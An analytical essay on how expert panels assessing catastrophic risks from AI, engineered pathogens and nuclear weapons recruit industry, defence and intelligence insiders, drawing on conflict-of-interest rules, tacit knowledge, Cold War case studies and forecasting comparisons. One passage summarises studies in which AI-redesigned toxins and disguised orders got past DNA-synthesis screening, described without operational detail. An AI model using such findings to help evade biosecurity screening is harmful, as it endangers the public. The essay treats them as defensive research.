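# Bringing industry, defence and intelligence experts into assessments of catastrophic risk

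## How expert panels on catastrophic risk choose their members

A catastrophic-risk assessment studies how a disaster that could harm humanity as a whole might come about, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The dangers assessed include advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), Congress used "global catastrophic risk" for events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale, and "existential risk" for outcomes that would end in human extinction. Congress also told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of both kinds of risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, wrote the assessment.

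Many public assessments come from scientific panels, which are groups of experts convened by a government, an international body or an academy to review the evidence on a question and publish an answer. Panels seldom run experiments. The US National Academies, a private institution that advises the federal government, has no research laboratories. Its committees hear invited witnesses and weigh published research, according to a guide for committee members that the US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe as a synthesis of existing research. Panels therefore begin mostly with what other people have chosen to publish.

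A government's own analysts write intelligence estimates for its leaders, using intercepted messages, satellite photographs and informants, and outsiders usually see a summary or nothing at all. The staff who write a company's risk report judge a product that they built and can examine from the inside, and the company decides how much to publish. Arms inspections are narrower in scope. Inspectors enter particular factories, laboratories or bases under a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution, and compare what they find with what the state declared. All three groups see things that an expert panel normally does not. The panel's advantage is that outsiders can read its argument and check its sources.

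### Four ways onto a panel

A nomination channel is the route by which names reach a panel. Four are common, and many panels use more than one.

Science academies run the oldest of these panels. When the US National Academies set up a committee, usually of 10 to 20 people, staff search the scholarly literature for candidates and ask the institution's members, professional associations and other authorities for suggestions. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the public can comment on it before the appointments become final. The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of academies of science, medicine and engineering, asks its member academies to nominate people for its study panels, partly because academies know their own candidates at first hand. Both procedures favour people with strong publication records and depend on whom academy members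 already know.

Governments nominate most authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual benchmark for newer panels. Observer organisations can also nominate people. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2024) chose 743 authors and editors from about 2,827 nominations, roughly one in four. Each government has a "focal point", an official who forwards its nominations. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*, the focal point checks each application against selection criteria before nominating anyone, and the IPCC's leadership, called the Bureau, makes the final choice.

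Nomination through governments favours experts whom officials trust. This narrows the pool only slightly in countries that forward every qualified name, but severely in countries that don't, and outsiders rarely learn which names a ministry left out. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings useless to policymakers.

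With an open call, candidates put themselves forward. In 2025 the European Commission invited applications for a panel of 60 experts to help enforce the EU's AI Act. It asked for a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests, according to its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. Applicants must hear of the call, want a job that is often unpaid and be free to describe their work on a form. Open calls therefore select for willingness to apply, which is a weakness when some of the best-informed people have employers who would rather they kept quiet.

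The last channel is choice by the chairs. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of procedural rules for what became the International AI Safety Report, the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the text, while countries nominate a separate advisory panel. The IPCC allows a smaller version of this, in which its Bureau may add experts whom nobody nominated but whose publications and work it knows. This channel lets a panel recruit people who would never apply and whom no ministry would name, but it is mostly limited to people the chair knows. None of the writers listed in the 2026 edition of the AI report gave an AI developer as an affiliation, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies appear among the reviewers of the draft.

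### Insiders and the terms that describe their position

These channels tend to miss insider experts. The table defines that term and five related ones, with a typical situation from each field.

| Term | Meaning | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider expert | A person whose relevant knowledge comes from working in a company, a defence establishment or an intelligence service, now or formerly | An engineer who tests a company's unreleased models | A scientist at a military biodefence laboratory | A physicist who designed warheads |
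| Personal capacity | Service on a panel as an individual who takes no instructions from an employer or government | A company scientist signs a finding that her employer disputes | A state virologist backs a finding that his minister dislikes | A physicist from a nuclear-armed state contradicts its official line |
| Classified information | Information whose disclosure a state forbids by law on grounds of national security | A spy agency's findings on a rival's military AI | An intelligence report on a suspected weapons laboratory | The internal dimensions of a warhead |
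| Security clearance | A state's permission for a named person to see classified information, usually limited to what the task requires | An academic may read one agency's file on AI-assisted hacking | A microbiologist may read a threat assessment but not learn who the informants were | An engineer may see the plans for one warhead component |
| Trade secret | Commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects | The recipe for training a model | A vaccine maker's production process | A fuel supplier's manufacturing method |
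| Capture | The bending of an assessment towards the interests or outlook of those it depends on for people, money or information | A panel softens a finding so that a company keeps supplying test data | Virologists go easy on a kind of experiment that their own field lives on | Members who all trained at weapons laboratories take the laboratories' assumptions for common sense |

Individual states grant security clearances, and none is valid worldwide, so an international panel cannot clear its members to read every country's classified files. Experts who serve in a personal capacity promise not to act on outside instructions. Members of US National Academies committees serve as individual experts and not as representatives of organisations, according to the National Academy of Engineering, and the European Commission forbids its experts to delegate their work. Neither rule changes who pays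 a member's salary or which colleagues they return to afterwards.

A warhead designer would probably be at a disadvantage in all four channels. Her best work is in classified reports, which a journal search would miss. Some panels formally require published work, including the UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war, which asked every applicant for a doctorate, ten years' experience and peer-reviewed articles (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, 2025). A designer with a few unclassified physics papers could still qualify. But her own government might be the only one able to vouch for her, and it has little reason to lend out someone who knows its secrets. A panel's chair is also unlikely to have met her.

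The biodefence scientist is in a somewhat better position, because work on vaccines and detection does get published. Work on how an attacker might make or spread a pathogen, which a catastrophic-risk panel would most want to hear about, is much less likely to be. Academy staff who judge him by his publication list will see a competent microbiologist with few publications, and will probably prefer a professor.

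AI company researchers may have published many papers, but their employers often keep confidential the training methods and internal test results that make them worth consulting. Their main obstacle is the conflict-of-interest rule, and the European Commission's is strict. Candidates may not be employees or contractors of any AI provider when they apply or at any time during the 24-month term. Taken literally, the rule requires researchers at AI companies to resign before applying, with no assurance of a seat, for a post that pays only when the Commission gives them a specific task. Former employees may apply if they declare their jobs and consultancies from the last five years. The 60 members the Commission appointed in June 2026 include people with industry experience, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

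Geography also limits the choice of experts. The Commission wanted at least four-fifths of its experts to be nationals of EU or associated European countries, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 seats for everyone else. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN AI panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

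The US National Academies are more flexible, at least on paper. Their guide bars anyone with a conflict of interest relevant to the committee's task, except in rare cases where the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable and publicly disclose it. A conflict is an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair the person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Strong opinions do not count as conflicts, and the Academies try to balance opinions across a committee.

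Rules based on financial interest work poorly for defence insiders. A scientist at a state weapons laboratory may have no financial stake in a committee's findings but still depend on her employer for her career, her clearance and most of what she knows. The Commission's ban does not cover an intelligence analyst who does not work for an AI provider. In practice, secrecy and a panel's remit are more likely than these rules to keep such people out. The UN General Assembly, for example, limited its AI panel to the non-military domain in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

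### Two demands that pull apart

A panel on catastrophic risk needs members who know the subject, but many experts in industry, defence and intelligence work for the institutions under assessment. The UN's AI panel reports that computing infrastructure, evaluation expertise and data "are concentrated where AI is built". A panel also needs to be independent of those institutions and able to show its evidence. Otherwise, readers have no particular reason to believe it over an intelligence estimate or a company's own report.

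Complaints that independence rules shut out the best people often come from parties with an interest in saying so. IAFNS's *How Experts Are Chosen to Inform Public Policy* includes a warning that ever stricter conflict-of-interest rules may bar the most experienced scientists, but IAFNS is an industry-funded body for food and nutrition science, so the warning deserves some scepticism. The academies have no obvious stake in seating industry employees, yet they concede much the same point. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* says that the most competent people in a field often hold posts that look like conflicts of interest, and that those posts may bring a panel insight it badly needs. The network concluded that no rigid standard would work, so it judges case by case and relies on the nominating academy to say whether a candidate's ties are a problem. That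 is sensible only if the academy judges its own nominee neutrally.

An insider could sway a panel too much even if everyone on it is honest. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) warns that members may defer too much to a colleague whose employer sponsors the work, and that this risk grows with the colleague's seniority and the institution's dependence on the sponsor. The policy covers the boards that oversee the Academies' programmes, not the committees that write reports. An insider on a risk panel could have the same effect simply because, on some questions, nobody else knows enough to contradict her.

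Excluding insiders does not guarantee a panel's independence either, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They assess independence from industry and independence from states separately, and find that the UN panel has demonstrated neither, though they say this is no evidence of capture. Their strongest criticism is that the panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet bases its claims about AI capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A panel with no company employees could do the same. Members can at least ask a company scientist on the panel how her firm arrived at a benchmark score, whereas with only the published score they have to accept or reject it without that explanation.

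Whether experts can disclose their evidence is a separate problem from whether they are independent. The US National Academies keep a public file of written material that outsiders submit to a committee, and the British rules for the AI report call for openness about sources, subject to government confidentiality and classification. A retired warhead designer with no remaining ties to her laboratory might satisfy every conflict-of-interest rule and still be unable to tell the panel, let alone its readers, the reasons for her views. A company researcher may have the opposite problem, because her employer might agree to release the data while still paying her salary. Resigning would end the salary but not her duty to keep the company's secrets.

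## What insiders know and whether it improves judgement

Recruiting a warhead designer or a company researcher is worth the effort only if she knows something that a panel could not learn from journals. Insiders can offer unpublished data, tacit knowledge (skill gained by practice that nobody can fully write down) and a sense of which questions matter. An employer can share data without lending staff, and an insider can explain which questions matter in an afternoon's conversation if the panel knows whom to invite, but the panel can draw on tacit knowledge only by involving the person who has it.

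### Unpublished data

Companies now build most of the AI that a risk panel would want to assess. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada also go into industry. According to the report's 2024 edition, 70.7% of those who graduated in 2022 went into industry and 20% into academia, compared with about 41% each in 2011. University researchers can test the models that companies release, but not those still under development, which are often stronger.

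METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a good deal of this hidden material while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access for eleven weeks but kept the right to redact what METR published. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

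METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up is even less certain.

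Public scores can reveal a change of pace without inside evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted trend curves to four measures of capability and found strong signs of acceleration in three. For Anthropic's recent models, though, public scores left room for doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same in public. METR's inspection gave some well-informed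 people who had discounted those statements a reason to take them more seriously.

Readers of the assessment must still take a lot on trust. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it despite having full access.

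A published summary can also lose the doubts in the original. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought a factor above 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which matters much more to a risk panel than the exact speed-up (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

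Inside data can also mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an earlier Anthropic report, lists internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who use the models as the non-public evidence behind the company's claims. The survey probably deserves the least weight, because measuring employees' productivity would be better than asking them about it. METR (2026) warns that in its early-2025 experiment people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average.

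Nuclear weapons laboratories also hold information that outsiders lack. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and most of the detailed measurements remain secret. Outsiders have estimated the size of many explosions from seismic records, much as Epoch AI estimates AI progress from public benchmarks. But seismic records contain very little information about why a particular design worked or failed.

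### Skill that does not fit on paper

Even a complete set of laboratory files would leave out part of what the staff know. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and pass on by impersonal means, such as a document. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps could not be.

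The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs in the wartime Manhattan Project underestimated how hard the work would be. In an article for The Independent, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. Decades later, designers told the two sociologists that computer codes could not fully predict how a weapon would behave. Experienced designers had to judge how far a new design could safely depart from ones that had worked, and newcomers learned to do this by working beside them for years. MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that if design and testing stopped for a generation, the skill would be lost as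 the people who had it died, and a state would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

History supports this only up to a point. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years, until 1949, to test its own. Britain, several of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took until 1952. But both countries had to produce plutonium from scratch, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper by Dennis in the CIA's journal, puts enriched uranium or plutonium first on its list of what a would-be nuclear state needs, along with specialists, money and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. These other needs make the effect of know-how hard to isolate.

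Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience try to design a nuclear bomb from published literature. Livermore's experts judged the design credible. But the physicists never had to build it, and when they described a test they wanted to run, laboratory staff worked out the likely result for them. The experiment is good evidence that competent outsiders can reach a workable design on paper, but weak evidence about whether they could build one.

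The loss of skill is clearest in manufacturing. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine warhead, but could no longer produce it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the 1980s process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Los Alamos later traced part of the trouble to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. Modern workers had been removing this impurity, but the material needed it. The original workers had not known that either, so interviewing all of them might not have solved the problem.

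Tacit knowledge matters at least as much in biology, because living material varies. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies judge biological threats, examines the 2002 laboratory synthesis of poliovirus. She describes a step that required an extract of human cells. Experienced virologists following the same written protocol got extracts of uneven quality, and success depended on know-how that the protocol did not contain. Many commentators had taken the experiment as proof that anyone with a published sequence could make a virus.

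Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view of whole weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which she interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, written procedures from an older military plant were not enough, and experienced staff had to adapt the process on site. She also argues that secrecy damaged the programmes because people who could not talk freely to colleagues duplicated work or left problems unsolved. A panel that recruits one veteran of such a programme should expect detailed knowledge of one part of it and very little knowledge of the neighbouring parts.

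These veterans worked for states that wanted large, stable stockpiles for use in war. Their experience may be less relevant to a small group that wanted a single attack, which might be able to skip many of the hard steps. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin still failed. Its failures don't show that every small group would fail, and better tools may have lowered some barriers since. Even so, a panel estimating how hard an attack would be should hear from people who have tried to grow and stabilise these agents, because published papers mostly record the experiments that worked.

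### Knowing what to ask

Some insiders are useful mainly because their daily work has shown them where problems arise. Most large companies that make DNA to order, for example, screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. An academic virologist could describe the dangerous sequences, but a screener knows what happens when the software flags an order because a gene in a harmless bacterium closely resembles one in a dangerous relative, and someone has to decide whether to ring the customer. A panel that had never spoken to a screener might spend its time on the list of forbidden sequences and miss questions a screener would probably ask, such as who pays for the follow-up, or what happens when one company refuses an order and the customer tries another.

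Some questions arise when AI researchers and industry experts work together. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team of Microsoft researchers and people from DNA synthesis and screening organisations, asked whether AI design tools could redesign toxins so that screening software would miss them. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and found that some screening programs let many of them through. After the developers patched the software, detection rose to about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function. The team combined the AI researchers' knowledge of what the design tools could do with the industry members' knowledge of how the screening software flagged sequences.

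Outsiders can also find questions that insiders have missed or preferred not to press. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported placing disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 DNA providers, 36 of which shipped them. People who work inside a screening system have a good sense of its everyday failures, but perhaps a weaker sense of how it would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

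Nuclear engineers have faced the opposite problem of seeing a danger and failing to interest anyone else. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, spent years pressing their superiors and the military about whether the heat of a crash or fire could set off a bomb's electrical system. Only people who knew the wiring were likely to raise this question about particular bombs already on aircraft, while outside critics of nuclear weapons mostly argued about strategy and the number of missiles.

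### Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

None of this shows that people with secret information reach better conclusions. Two Cold War disputes about biological weapons are a fair test, because in both the American government had secret evidence and some of the same outside scientists challenged it.

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. American intelligence analysts suspected Compound 19, a military facility in the city. They had satellite photographs and émigré reports, some of which described victims with lung disease, which tainted meat would not normally cause. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, consulted on the case at the CIA in 1980. He concluded that the Soviet explanation was plausible on the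 evidence available and that only an independent on-site investigation could settle the matter. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, and several American scientists who heard it thought the meat explanation held up.

Outside scientists could not investigate in the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Meselson led a team there that interviewed victims' families and worked out where the victims had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in villages much farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in 1994, Meselson and colleagues showed that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from the military facility. Local pathologists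 had also risked their own safety to keep autopsy material showing that victims had inhaled the spores.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a 2026 paper, traces the release to an exhaust vent where workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but other estimates ran as high as a thousand deaths. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The visiting scientists eventually proved that the American analysts had been right about the source of the outbreak.

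The government did much worse over yellow rain. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds. The evidence included refugees' accounts of a yellow substance falling from aircraft and a few samples in which an American university laboratory had found the poisons. Other laboratories found that the yellow spots were full of pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to carry the poison into the lungs.

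Meselson, the bee biologist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the yellow rain was bee droppings. Asian honeybees defecate in flight, sometimes in large swarms, and their droppings are yellow and full of pollen. The pollen grains in the samples were hollow, as they would be after a bee had digested them. In 1984 members of the team were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand. Meanwhile, a British government laboratory and the US Army's chemical laboratory had tested dozens of samples without confirming that the poisons were present, and an American field team had failed to confirm the refugees' accounts. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson described these failures in *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987).

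The United States has never formally withdrawn the charge. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, who reviewed declassified files in 2007, thought the evidence supported the view that some kind of chemical attack had taken place. That is possible, because the finding that bees produced the yellow spots does not rule out every attack that refugees reported. But it did remove the physical evidence on which the public accusation mainly relied.

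Meselson was wrong about Sverdlovsk and right about yellow rain, so his judgement can hardly explain the difference. The decisive evidence about Sverdlovsk was the locations of the victims and the condition of their lungs, and the Soviet state controlled access to both. The émigrés' reports were secondhand but contained information that Meselson could not check from Harvard. The decisive evidence about yellow rain was on leaves in Southeast Asia, and expertise in bees was more useful for interpreting it than a security clearance. Some of the secret evidence also counted against the US government's case. An outsider who had seen the negative test results in 1982 would have had better grounds for scepticism than the public did.

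Two cases chosen for their contrast show little about how often insiders are right. Meselson also complicates the comparison, because he saw some of the secret evidence on Sverdlovsk during his time at the CIA and still misjudged the outbreak. Hundreds of scored judgements would be better evidence.

### Forecasting with and without secrets

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament in which teams of outsiders estimated the chances of events in world politics. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and named its best forecasters "superforecasters", won the tournament. At the same time, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network. Analysts used points to trade shares in possible outcomes, and the price of a share served as the group's estimate of that outcome's probability.

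In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The claim has been repeated for years. When it was published, fewer than a fifth of the questions in the study usually cited for it had closed, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project.

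In that study, an unpublished 2015 paper, Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The classified market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

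The best method, however, was a formula that took the latest forecasts from a large pool of volunteers, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined estimate closer to 0 or 100%. The researchers picked it once the outcomes were known, as the most accurate of about twenty methods, although several others came within 2% of it. The pool included both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so Goldstein and colleagues did not compare superforecasters alone with the analysts, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge.

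It is fairer to compare the classified prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's own market, which was open to people without clearances. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), concludes that the two markets did about equally well, while the simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a member of the Good Judgment side who put the project's lead over the classified market at 25 or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. This also suggests that the two markets performed similarly. On that evidence, secret information gave the analysts no measurable advantage, and most of the project's lead probably came from the way it combined its forecasts.

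There are other reasons not to judge the analysts harshly. Only people with clearances could trade on their market, which kept it small. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on the review that the questions ranged widely, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. He also cites experiments in which people gave information more weight simply because it was secret, which would mislead some analysts. The biggest limit is the choice of questions. Volunteers without clearances had to be able to read them, and somebody had to be able to determine the answers, mostly from news reports. That excludes many of the questions on which secret information would help most, such as whether a particular building houses a weapons laboratory.

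In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of routine reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, and they distinguished events that happened from events that did not. One of the two researchers wrote in Policy Options that the analysts' errors were mostly towards underconfidence and that senior analysts did better than junior ones. In a larger follow-up of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the researchers found the same strengths in the 2,013 they could score, and could not attribute them to easy topics. However, no outsiders answered the same questions, and the analysts may have owed their accuracy to secret information, experience or a sensible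 choice of what to predict.

One experiment comes closer to measuring what an intelligence report adds. Researchers took 99 forecasting questions from 41 American intelligence reports, posted them on the intelligence community's classified prediction market, and asked five experienced analysts to forecast the answers before and after reading the relevant report. Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. Before reading, the analysts, working alone, averaged a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, which is no real difference. Afterwards their average improved to 0.150, but the gain was uneven. The second forecast was closer to the truth in 113 cases and further away in 91, a split that chance could easily produce.

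In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the forecast that the report implied, and the new estimate was more accurate in 32 of them. The numbers are small and only five people took part, but readers sometimes seem to have got more from a report's account of the situation than from its predictions.

### Questions on which inside access helps

Inside access helps most when the answer already exists and someone is withholding it. The source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was such a question, and so is the capability of an AI company's unreleased models. Public evidence can narrow the possible answers, sometimes considerably, but a company or government that controls the rest of the evidence can prolong the dispute for years. For these questions, a panel needs the raw evidence more than an insider's opinion of it. The METR assessment shows what a panel would gain and how much its readers might still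 have to take on trust.

Assessors need to consult insiders directly about how difficult a task would be, for example how long a small group would take to produce a usable pathogen, or a state to restart a warhead line after thirty years. Someone who has done the work will know which steps fail and how often. She may also overestimate the obstacles that gave her trouble and underestimate newer ways around them, so her estimate needs checking against recent laboratory results.

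Classified access has not shown a clear benefit in forecasting general world events over the next few months, and good methods of combining forecasts have probably mattered more. When the evidence is physical and anyone can obtain it, a panel should look for the relevant specialist, whoever employs her. The bee biologist in the yellow rain dispute had no inside knowledge, and a panel of weapons experts would probably not have thought to invite him.

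None of these comparisons covers the estimates catastrophic-risk panels are most often asked for, such as the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the next thirty years. Forecasting tournaments can score questions that close within a year, but nobody has a track record on events that have not happened yet. A weapons scientist's estimate of the overall probability therefore deserves no special deference, even when her explanation of how a weapon works does.

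## How many insiders nomination and open calls have reached

Weapons scientists and company researchers face many obstacles to joining expert panels, but some do serve on them. Two scientists from nuclear weapons laboratories sit on the UN's panel on nuclear war, and staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft sit on its AI panel. The membership lists only partly show whether these members brought anything that outsiders lacked.

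### Two panels on nuclear war

In July 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 21 members of the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. Qualified people could put themselves forward, and states and academic institutions could nominate candidates. Guterres also took recommendations from UN agencies, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel must assess how a nuclear war would affect the climate, health, farming and society, from the first days to decades later. The General Assembly will consider its report in 2027.

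Most of the panel's members are academics or public officials in fields such as radiation protection, atmospheric chemistry, epidemiology and animal nutrition. Two work for institutions that design nuclear weapons: Manvendra Dubey at Los Alamos and Zhao Wuwen at the China Academy of Engineering Physics. None of the biographies in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war* mentions a career in designing warheads, planning nuclear strikes or analysing intelligence. Short biographies can leave out early jobs, though, so the panel may include a former insider or two.

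The committee behind the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) had a higher proportion of insiders than the UN panel. Five of its 15 members had worked for the military, an intelligence office or a laboratory that does nuclear security work. The table lists them with the two from the UN panel.

| Member | Panel | Employer | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manvendra Dubey | UN | Los Alamos | Wildfire smoke, methane leaks, climate models |
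| Zhao Wuwen | UN | China Academy of Engineering Physics | Arms control, verification of disarmament, nuclear strategy |
| Mengdawn Cheng (co-chair) | US | Oak Ridge | Soot from engines, uranium particles in air |
| Katherine Lundquist | US | Livermore | Models of how fallout and other releases spread |
| William Tedeschi | US | Formerly Sandia and the Energy Department's intelligence office | Nuclear weapon systems and their effects |
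| Michael Elliott | US | Formerly the Air Force and the Joint Staff | Policy on using nuclear weapons, arms-control talks |
| Jason Knouft | US | Formerly the State Department's intelligence bureau | Rivers, climate and water security |

Two of these are doubtful as insiders. Knouft is a university biologist who spent about a year at the State Department as a climate and water analyst. Oak Ridge is mostly a civilian laboratory, although Cheng has worked on Defense Department projects for two decades. Even if neither counts, the American committee had three insiders among its 15 members, compared with two among 21 on the UN panel.

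Geography probably explains much of the difference. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and in the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) governments asked Guterres to balance the panel by region and gender. The National Academies could recruit from one country, whose weapons complex employs tens of thousands of people. They also found former insiders, who don't need an employer's permission to take part.

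### What an employee brings

A panel includes an institution's knowledge when something known inside the institution, but not outside it, affects what the panel writes. Giving an employee a seat does not guarantee this, because the employee may work on something unrelated to the panel's question, or may know the answer and be unable to give it. A panel can also get the knowledge without an employee present, from a document, a site visit, a retired engineer or a law that compels disclosure.

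Dubey's case shows how misleading an employer's name can be. He is an atmospheric scientist with 168 publications who has spent three decades measuring gases and particles in the air. His work on how wildfire smoke cools the climate is useful to the panel because soot from burning cities might block sunlight and cause a long cooling known as nuclear winter. He would be an equally strong candidate if he worked at a university. Most of what he knows about smoke is already in journals, and nothing in his biography suggests that he works on warheads.

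Zhao is closer to weapons work. He has taken measurements on a fast burst reactor, which produces short, intense pulses of radiation that weapons laboratories use to imitate part of a nuclear explosion. He now directs his academy's centre for strategic studies and has written many reports for government departments. He may well know more than any other member about how Chinese officials think about nuclear war. But he specialises in arms control and other states' nuclear policies, while the panel studies what happens after nuclear weapons explode.

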